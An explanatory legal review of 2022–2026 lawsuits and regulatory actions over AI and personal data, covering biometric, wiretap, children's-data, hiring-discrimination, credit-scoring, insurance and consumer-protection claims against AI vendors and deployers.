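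In August 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. Reginald Clay, a lorry driver, had alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans at Union Pacific's railway facilities. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the amendment to his case and others already pending because it changed the remedy but not what the law required of companies, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Hutchinson points out in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* that the federal court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, so a state court could still disagree.

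The first row of the table uses Clay's figures. The other two are invented examples with 200 workers per employer, 500 scans per worker and $1,000 per violation.

| Claim | One recovery per scan | One recovery per person |
|---|---|---|
| Clay alone, 1,500 scans at $5,000 | $7,500,000 | $5,000 |
| One employer's workforce | $100,000,000 | $200,000 |
| A time-clock vendor serving 100 such employers | $10,000,000,000 | $20,000,000 |

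With the odds and one-third fee assumed in the clinic example, a lawyer can expect to earn about a tenth of the sum at stake. For a suit against the single employer, that is now $20,000, far less than a class action costs to run, though the act's separate award of legal fees would help a lawyer who won. For a suit against the vendor, it is $2,000,000. As in the clinic example, lawyers therefore have a reason to sue the vendor rather than the small employer. They had begun to do so before the amendment, and Kronos, which supplied time clocks to many employers, agreed in 2022 to pay $15.3 million.

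Large companies still face very large claims. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports on a class action over the way iPhones analyse faces in photographs. At $5,000 each, $32.5bn would correspond to 6.5 million people. In October a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*). But experts expect the Clay ruling to reduce settlement values, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

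A claimant also has to sue a company that has the data. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that Samsung defeated a similar class action because its phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data. But using a contractor does not necessarily protect a business. In 2022 a jury held the railway company BNSF responsible for taking 45,600 drivers' fingerprints without consent, although a contractor ran the system at its gates. The judge first awarded $228 million, then ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

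### Recorded calls and chats

California's 1967 wiretap statute forbids outsiders to listen in on a conversation and allows a claimant $5,000 per violation without proof of loss. When a customer calls a business, the business is a party to the call and so cannot eavesdrop on it. An AI company that transcribes the call for the business may be an outsider, in which case the customer can bring the eavesdropping claim against the AI company rather than the business.

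Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) describes two tests that judges have used to decide whether a supplier is an outsider. Under the extension test, a supplier is treated as an extension of the business unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the capability test, it is an outsider if it could use the conversation that way, whether or not it does. Most judges now prefer the capability test. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called Verizon sued Google over software that transcribed and analysed customer service calls. Google replied that its contract prohibited it from using the calls without its client's permission. The judge applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the case.

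The capability test favors claimants because it can make a supplier liable for something it promised not to do and may never have done. The argument for the test is that callers cannot see the contract or check whether the supplier keeps to it. To avoid liability, a supplier would have to build a system that cannot reuse the calls, or make sure that callers consent.

Another judge let similar claims proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for Domino's restaurants. The plaintiffs in four combined suits accuse Otter.ai of sending its note-taking software into online meetings without the participants' consent. Their joint complaint contains 17 claims, including one under the Illinois act.

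The business using an AI tool can itself be sued under a neighbouring section of the California statute, which bans recording a confidential conversation unless everyone consents. A patient in San Diego sued the healthcare provider Sharp, alleging that an AI tool recorded appointments and wrote in patients' records that they had consented. The claim targets Sharp, the deployer, because the recording allegedly took place in its own consulting rooms.

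A chatbot's developer is often a party to its users' conversations, and federal law generally lets a party to a conversation intercept it. A California woman sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that code embedded in ChatGPT's website sent users' questions to Meta and Google, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) reports. Her federal wiretap claim may therefore depend on an exception for interceptions made to commit another wrong. Two other users allege that outside reviewers have read millions of private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, a claim that would not depend on whether OpenAI had the right to read the chats.

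### Children's data at OpenAI

On 13 October 2026 a parent filed a proposed nationwide class action against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of two Hawaii children, aged 12 and 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the case rests on contract law. To open a ChatGPT account, a child gives a name, claims to be at least 13 and clicks "Continue" to accept the terms. California's Family Code bars minors from making contracts about personal property outside their immediate possession or control. The claimants argue that the terms were therefore void from the start and OpenAI never had permission to take the children's data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports a further allegation that OpenAI trained its models on the data.

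If the terms are void, so is their arbitration clause, and the claimants can still sue as a class. They also do not have to show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Their class includes every American who, since November 2022, clicked "Continue" while under 18 and then typed something, even those who lied about their age.

The plaintiffs seek punitive damages, a declaration that the terms are void, and the return of OpenAI's gains, including an equity stake or its cash value. They argue in the complaint that a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine owes the value of the wine. Each child's share would depend on how many tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) the child had contributed.

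The claim for money looks weaker than the claim about the terms. Three months earlier, Hamilton had noted in the Clearview case that the law of unjust enrichment differs so much between states that a nationwide class may be unsuitable for trial. OpenAI's terms specify California law, but claimants who call the terms void can hardly rely on that clause. The children have one advantage over Clearview's class, because they typed their data into private chats rather than posting it publicly. OpenAI will probably answer that its terms are an ordinary contract, which minors can usually make and later cancel. No court has ruled yet. Bernard and Hendrix report that some of the eight state suits filed the next day also include privacy claims.

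### Model developers and European regulators

A developer that gathers personal data to train a model is normally the controller for training. The position of a business that adopts the finished model is less clear. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so that a business does not process any merely by keeping a copy. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, declined to adopt that as a general rule in its *Opinion 28/2024*. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is very little chance of anyone extracting the data. It also expects a business that adopts a model to make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully. (A separate GDPR rule on automated decisions applies to credit scoring.)

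Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against ChatGPT. A bug exposed some users' data on 20 March 2023, and ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the Garante, had begun training its models before identifying a legal basis for doing so, had told people too little about its use of their data, and had no system for checking ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run an information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier.

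In March 2026, Rome's civil court annulled the whole decision without considering whether any of these findings was right (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that handles data across several member states normally answers to the authority in the country of its main European establishment. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed by then. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that a pending case has to move when the company's establishment changes, and that the Garante should have sent its file to Ireland.

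The ruling sensibly stops several countries from punishing one company for the same conduct, but it also let OpenAI change regulators in the middle of an investigation. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The ruling also weakens noyb's attempt to keep the Holmen complaint in Norway.

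A company with no European office cannot use the one-stop shop, so any national authority can pursue it. In 2025 Italy's Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. However, fines are hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

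The British case against Clearview has depended on whether UK law applies to the company. The Information Commissioner's Office fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview had no British customers by then. In 2023 a tribunal ruled for the company because it served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose activities UK data protection law does not cover. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI* highlights the tribunal's finding that Clearview's processing related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, even though its clients did the monitoring. UK law can apply to a foreign company on that basis, so a vendor can be covered because of what its customers do with its product.

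In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal overturned the lower tribunal's decision in October and held that the regulator had jurisdiction. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) explains that the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back to the lower tribunal. In December 2025, Clearview received permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending in March. Four years after the fine, no appeal body had ruled on whether Clearview's conduct was lawful.

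### Whether data is the real complaint

Williams spent 30 hours in custody for a theft he did not commit and received $300,000. Under the per-scan rule, Clay's claim over fingerprint scans could have been worth 25 times as much. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, notes in *Major Biometric Win for Business in Illinois* that there was no evidence of actual harm to Clay or the two other claimants in the appeal. Critics can fairly object that such claims treat another kind of harm, or no harm at all, as a data harm, and that the money goes to the wrong people.

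Data claims can also pay seriously injured people little. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for several days over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after a Clearview search wrongly identified him. Under the Clearview settlement, a Georgia resident like Reid would have received one share, while an Illinois resident nobody had ever searched for would have received ten. Reid sued the Louisiana officers instead. The OpenAI children's claim has the same weakness, because the child who typed the most would receive the most, whatever ChatGPT wrote back.

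The choice of claim also affects the remedy. An employer that breaks the Illinois act can keep scanning fingerprints once its workers have signed a consent form. OpenAI could answer the children's complaint by getting valid consent from their parents, without changing the chatbot. That would do little if the real worry is that children confide in ChatGPT too much.

Defenders of data claims reply that no other claims offer workable remedies when a harm is hidden or spread thinly across many people. A person can't sue over a face search that nobody told them about, and few lawyers would take a case worth $1,000. The ACLU's settlement is good evidence for this view because it ended Clearview's private business without anyone having to prove that a particular search had hurt a particular person. Payments under the Illinois act have also included $650 million from Facebook and $100 million from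 Google.

Settlements like Clearview's may deter companies, but they do little to compensate individuals. If 100 million people had claimed equal parts of the Clearview stake, each would have received about 52 cents before legal fees. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* describes a $62 million settlement over location data in which the money goes to the lawyers and outside organisations, because the judges accepted that paying everyone in the class was infeasible.

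Constitutional claims can also work. Williams won money and new police rules with one, but he could bring it only because the police had arrested him, and he learned about the search from a detective's remark that the computer must have got it wrong.

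## Suing over an automated decision

Most people rejected by software learn less about the reason than Williams did. A rejected job applicant usually gets a form email, which may help explain why recorded incidents of AI discrimination far outnumber the lawsuits over them. Anyone who suspects the software has at least two possible defendants, the organisation that used it and the company that sold it. Employment discrimination law mainly addresses employers, so a claimant who wants to sue the vendor has to argue that it was doing the employer's job or bring a claim unrelated to discrimination.

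### Intent and disparate impact

The simplest hiring case involved no vendor. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified people. One applicant found out by reapplying with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and getting an interview. In August 2023 the company, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $365,000, at most about $1,800 for each person, and to invite the rejected applicants to apply again.

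The intentional discrimination claim in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* was strong because somebody had allegedly written age limits into the program. Most hiring tools contain no such rule. A model that learns from a company's past hires may favour recent graduates even though nobody decided to exclude older people. The law does not treat software as having intentions, and the software's maker can honestly say that nobody wanted the result. Showing that the maker knew about the result is not enough, because American courts require a purpose to discriminate.

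Disparate impact claims avoid this problem. They challenge a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than another. The US Supreme Court recognised them in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. A claimant must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job, but the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a fairer alternative.

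Because plaintiffs need statistics to show that a tool discriminates, a vendor can be easier to sue than any one of its customers. Suppose a tool advances 15 of an employer's 50 male applicants and 9 of its 50 female applicants. Women advance at 60 per cent of the men's rate, well below the 80 per cent that federal agencies have long used as a warning sign. But the gap is only about 1.4 standard deviations, and courts usually look for two or three before they rule out chance. If 100 employers had the same results, the gap across all 10,000 applicants would be about 14 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the tool works much the same way for every employer, which vendors dispute.

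In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact doctrine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general replied in September 2026 that the doctrine remains valid. Private claimants can still rely on it, but the EEOC is now unlikely to help them.

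### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use software from Workday, a human resources company, and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

The federal discrimination statutes cover employers, their agents, and employment agencies. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He tried again, arguing that Workday was the employers' agent. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him, according to another firm, Epstein Becker Green.

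Lin accepted the agent argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But she held that an agent is anyone to whom an employer delegates one of its traditional functions, and the employers had allegedly let Workday's tools reject applicants or move them forward. Mobley sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. That suggests nobody read it, though an employer can also automate rejections with a simple rule of its own, such as a required licence.

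At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that an employer that didn't know about the design would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. However, she said a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort staff by date of birth and reject everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

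The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, though Mobley may revive them if he finds evidence of intent. She also dismissed a claim that Workday aided and abetted its customers' discrimination under California law. That claim required Mobley to name employers that had discriminated and show that Workday knew, but his whole complaint was about Workday's own conduct.

A second California claim avoided the difficulty. In June 2026 Lin let the claimants, who by then included three women, sue Workday directly under the same state statute, the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). She relied on a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent is liable for its "own engagement in FEHA-regulated activities". Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability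 therefore does not depend on whether its customers are liable. Because the claimants alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools in California, the statute can also protect people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere.

The age claim has become the largest part of the case. In the District Court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join. Workday had argued that there was nobody to invite because it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' chances of success. Lin pointed out that its website advertised "job recommendations" and that one of its tools rated how well applicants' skills matched a vacancy, from "strong" to "low". She held that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, was the same for all the applicants, however much weight each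 employer gave the ratings. Her ruling was provisional and would be reviewed after both sides had exchanged evidence.

The age claim also has a legal weakness. The federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age discrimination statute allows only employees to bring disparate impact claims. Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants can bring them too, partly because the EEOC has long read the statute that way, as HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with her, the federal age claims of everyone who joined will fail, regardless of the evidence about the software.

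More than 15,000 people had joined the group by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the claimants' request for further nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". The three features in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Workday also argues that there is no evidence that the software ever scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

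Workday points out that the claimants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence against the claimants, because most applications for most jobs fail, so individual accounts of rejection could hardly show a difference. A useful comparison would be between the success rates of older and younger applicants at the employers that used a feature. Workday says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the data exchanged in the case do not include it. Unless the claimants can estimate ages another way, for example from graduation years, they will struggle to prove a disparity, and the argument over who counts as an agent will have helped them little.

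### Eightfold's scores as consumer reports

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, in a California state court in January 2026. They do not have to prove a disparity. Their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice allege in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from public websites and other sources, and scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success". Employers typically look only at applicants with high scores.

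The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers more than credit. A "consumer report" includes any communication by a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a business expects to use in deciding whether to employ them. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. People have the right to see what an agency holds on them and to dispute errors. The claimants say Eightfold let them do neither.

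Eightfold replies that it is a software company whose customers use its product internally (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It also denies compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). TechTarget's commentary *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) supports Eightfold, arguing that legislatures should write rules for such tools and courts shouldn't stretch an old statute to cover them.

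Eightfold's best precedent is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company, licensed software that lenders used to check whether it would buy a loan. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders assembled and evaluated the information. Kistler's case has since moved to a federal court in California, which must follow that ruling. To distinguish their case, the claimants will need to prove that Eightfold adds material of its own. They allege that it draws on more than 1.5 billion data points, including the profiles of more than a billion people. If it only compares a CV with a job advertisement, its role looks much like Fannie Mae's.

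The possible payments are small for each person but large in total. Statutory damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to National Law Review. "Wilful" includes reckless conduct, but the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a company is not reckless if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear statute. After *Zabriskie*, Eightfold can argue that its reading was reasonable even if a judge rejects that reading. If that argument succeeded, applicants would have to prove an actual loss, and few could show that a score kept them from getting a particular job.

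| | *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* | *Mobley v. Workday* | *Kistler v. Eightfold* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant and role | The employer | The vendor, as the employers' agent | The vendor, as a consumer reporting agency |
| What the claimant must prove | The company rejected people because of their age | The tool caused worse results for a protected group | Eightfold assembled or evaluated information about applicants and supplied reports on them |
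| Does bias matter? | Yes, and it must be intentional | Yes, but intent does not matter | No |
| Remedy | $365,000 and invitations to apply again | Mainly lost pay and an order to change the tool | $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation; access to reports and a chance to correct them |
| Position | Settled in August 2023 | Hearing on the group claims in March 2027 | Eightfold completed its written case for dismissal in July 2026 |

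Under Title VII, the main federal employment statute, claimants can win punitive damages and compensation for distress only for intentional discrimination. Mobley's race claim does not require proof of intent, so it is easier to prove than an intent claim but worth less.

### A tenant's score and an insurer's prediction

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have paid much of the rent. SafeRent Solutions, a tenant screening company, gave her a score of 324, below the 443 the building required. She offered references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

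Louis and others sued both SafeRent and the management company. They alleged that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more. SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and did not decide who got a home. In July 2023 a federal judge let the disparate impact claims go ahead under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts discrimination law. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to deny someone housing, or otherwise make it unavailable, because of race, and the ban is not limited to landlords. Louis therefore did not need the agency argument that Mobley depends on.

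SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, roughly half of it for the lawyers. For five years, it also cannot give landlords anywhere in the country scores for applicants with vouchers unless an independent expert has validated the scoring model. A suit against the management company alone could have changed the policy only in the buildings that company ran.

The claimants against UnitedHealth had to base their case on a promise. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days because of an estimate, made by a program called nH Predict, of how long he should need care. The family says it paid about $150,000 over the following year. They and other families sued in Minnesota in November 2023.

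Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, which is private insurance that the federal government pays for, and federal law overrides most state rules about such plans. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim therefore dismissed the families' claims of unfair insurance practices, bad faith and unjust enrichment. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that goes with it. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. Tunheim could check whether the company had kept that promise without deciding what care Medicare should pay for.

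The families also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. But they say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Those patients probably have unusually strong cases, so the 90 per cent figure shows little about the other denials. The contract claim does not depend on the error rate, since the families need to prove only that software took a decision reserved for people.

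A contract claim can also be brought only against the insurer. UnitedHealth owns the company that made nH Predict, so in Lokken's case the distinction between the insurer and the tool's maker hardly mattered. Humana, a rival insurer, used the same tool, and its members sued Humana in Kentucky.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency ran an automated fraud system, MiDAS, from October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If nobody replied within about ten days, the system could record fraud without staff reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took wages and tax refunds to collect the debt. The agency stopped relying on fully automated findings in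 2015. When it reviewed about 22,000 of them, it found that 93 per cent were wrong.

Discrimination law was little help to people such as Patti Jo Cahoo, because the system had harmed claimants of every kind. She and others relied instead on the constitutional right to due process, which entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes their property. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, they sued agency officials and three companies that had worked on the system. A private company can be liable on a constitutional claim only if it acted together with the state or in the state's place.

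The officials argued that they had not personally decided anyone's case. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let the due process claim proceed against them because the claimants alleged that the officials had helped set up or run a system that gave people no fair chance to respond. The court rejected claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure.

The case ended in 2023 with no judgment against the officials or the companies. People got money from another suit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in which they sued in state court the agency that had taken their money, rather than the software companies. Federal courts generally cannot award damages against a state, but in 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that the agency could owe damages for violating the state constitution. The agency then agreed to pay $20 million.

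### Scores and drivers in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article applies to controllers, so a company that produces scores can argue that its customer made the decision, while the customer can argue that a member of its staff did.

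The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the first half of that argument in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. She complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, and when it declined to act, she took it to court. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

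The court's main reason resembled the one Lin later gave in *Mobley*. If only the bank had made a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain it. The court therefore placed the duty on SCHUFA, which now needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law, for any score that a lender treats as decisive. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers regarded the score as important but not decisive. The ruling does not apply to customers who can show this.

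In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The agency might satisfy the duty by telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If it claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which will weigh her interest against the agency's.

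If an explanation of this kind had shown Mobley that an earlier graduation date lowered his rating, he would have had evidence of age discrimination without a statistical study. American law has no general right to such an explanation, though the Eightfold claimants are trying to establish a partial one through the 1970 act.

Uber and Ola, a ride-hailing company from India, could not blame a customer, because each had built its own system and used it on its own drivers. British and Portuguese drivers sued them in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed each case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was "not much more than a purely symbolic act", so Article 22 applied. It ordered both companies to explain some of their automated decisions, including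 how they scored drivers' likelihood of fraud, but did not give the drivers their work back. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay penalties of €584,000.

### When vendor and customer blame each other

Like the clinic and the start-up in the invented example, real vendors and their customers tend to blame each other. Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. Louis's landlord said it could not change SafeRent's result, and SafeRent said the landlord decided. Both statements may be true if a vendor sells a recommendation that its customers follow without thinking. The legal claims treat that situation differently.

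A disparate impact claim against an employer needs no proof that the employer knew about the bias, so blaming the software is not a defence. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has put this rule into a statute, in force since October 2026. To defend itself, the employer has to show that the software's ranking of applicants measures something the job requires, but it may have no access to the model, and only the vendor may know what the ranking measures. If the employer loses, it cannot normally use Title VII to make the vendor contribute to what it owes, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that the statute gives no such right. It must rely on its contract with the vendor instead.

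Suing only the vendor is riskier for applicants. If Lin agrees that each employer's decisions must be examined separately, the members of the group will have to pursue their claims individually. By then it will probably be too late to sue most of the employers, since an applicant normally has to complain to the EEOC within 180 or 300 days of a rejection. Mobley could not easily have sued the employers in time either, because he would have had to know which of the 100 or more had switched on the tools, and Workday and its customers hold those records. Colorado has tried to divide responsibility between vendors and employers by statute.

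The Eightfold claim does not depend on who rejected the applicant, because the alleged violation is complete once Eightfold supplies a report without following the rules. Winning the claim would not establish that any rejection was wrong, but it could expose Eightfold's customers to lawsuits. Employers that use consumer reports must get the applicant's written permission and provide a copy of the report before rejecting the applicant because of it. If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, its customers have probably been breaking those rules too, although Kistler and Bhaumik have not sued them.

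Under *SCHUFA*, a scoring company's responsibility depends on how heavily its customer relies on the score, and the person scored usually cannot see this. A lender that wants to protect the scoring company can have an employee approve every result. The Amsterdam judges disregarded a review of that kind, but they had evidence of what Uber's reviewers did. Someone refused a loan would need similar evidence from the bank to prove a case against the credit agency.

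## Suing over misleading or unfair conduct

An attorney general who suspects a company of deceiving the public can usually make it hand over documents before filing a lawsuit, but a rejected job applicant or a bereaved parent normally has to sue and survive a motion to dismiss to get them. When Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in January 2026, it relied partly on records the company had already produced. The company had marked those records confidential, so the state blacked out parts of the public complaint.

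The state suits over AI rest mainly on consumer protection statutes, which ban deceptive and unfair business practices. A state claiming deception compares what the company told the public with how the product generally behaves. It can win without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, whereas a family suing over a death has to show what the chatbot did to one person. The defendant in a deception claim is whoever made the statements, normally the company that offers the product under its own name.

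### What the state has to prove

Florida bans any statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead" a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment, according to the test quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the statement. Only the complaint's separate fraud claim, which requires reliance, alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances. Florida also pleads negligence and strict liability, for which it will have to prove injury and cause much as the families do. The state could therefore fail to prove that ChatGPT caused any death and still collect penalties for misleading advertising.

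Arizona and Kansas ban deceptive practices whether or not they mislead anyone. In Iowa, the attorney general can generally get refunds or an order to stop without proving reliance, damage or intent to deceive, while a private consumer must have lost money or property. In 2004, California voters similarly restricted private suits under the state's Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property. California can penalize a company without proof of intent, while Kentucky and Florida can fine one only for wilful violations, though in Florida it is enough that the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

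States also avoid two problems that private claimants face. They never accepted the terms of service, so the company cannot force them into arbitration. Section 230 also gives a company little protection for statements it wrote itself.

Penalties depend heavily on how a judge counts violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting about 275,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each. An appeals court later cut the total to about $302 million because the state had not proved what sales staff said in conversation.

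Eleven states sued chatbot companies in four rounds during 2026.

| Suit | Defendants | Main law | Civil penalty sought | Other remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 8 January | Character Technologies and its two founders | Consumer protection and data protection statutes, unjust enrichment | $2,000 per wilful violation | Orders to stop; surrender of gains |
| Florida, 1 June | Five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Consumer protection statute, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation | Damages; parental consent before collecting data from under-13s |
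| Eight states, 14 October | OpenAI | Each state's consumer protection statute, with privacy claims in some suits | Varies by state | Damages; changes to ChatGPT; in some suits, limits on self-improving models |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Refunds; surrender of profits; an end to the nuisance |

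No court appears to have ruled yet on the merits of any of them.

### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes safety statements from Character.AI spanning nearly three years. In January 2023 its co-founder Noam Shazeer said it would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". A year later the company's website said its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". In October 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, spoke of building "the safest AI platform on the planet" for entertainment. Kentucky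 contrasts these statements with evidence that characters encouraged suicide and that some calling themselves psychologists gave children mental health advice.

The company can argue that several of these statements are aspirations, since "should never" describes a goal. American courts also often excuse vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable buyer takes them literally. Kentucky's case looks stronger on what the company left out. The state alleges that Character Technologies never told consumers that its chatbots would assure children they were real people, or that the company lacked effective age checks.

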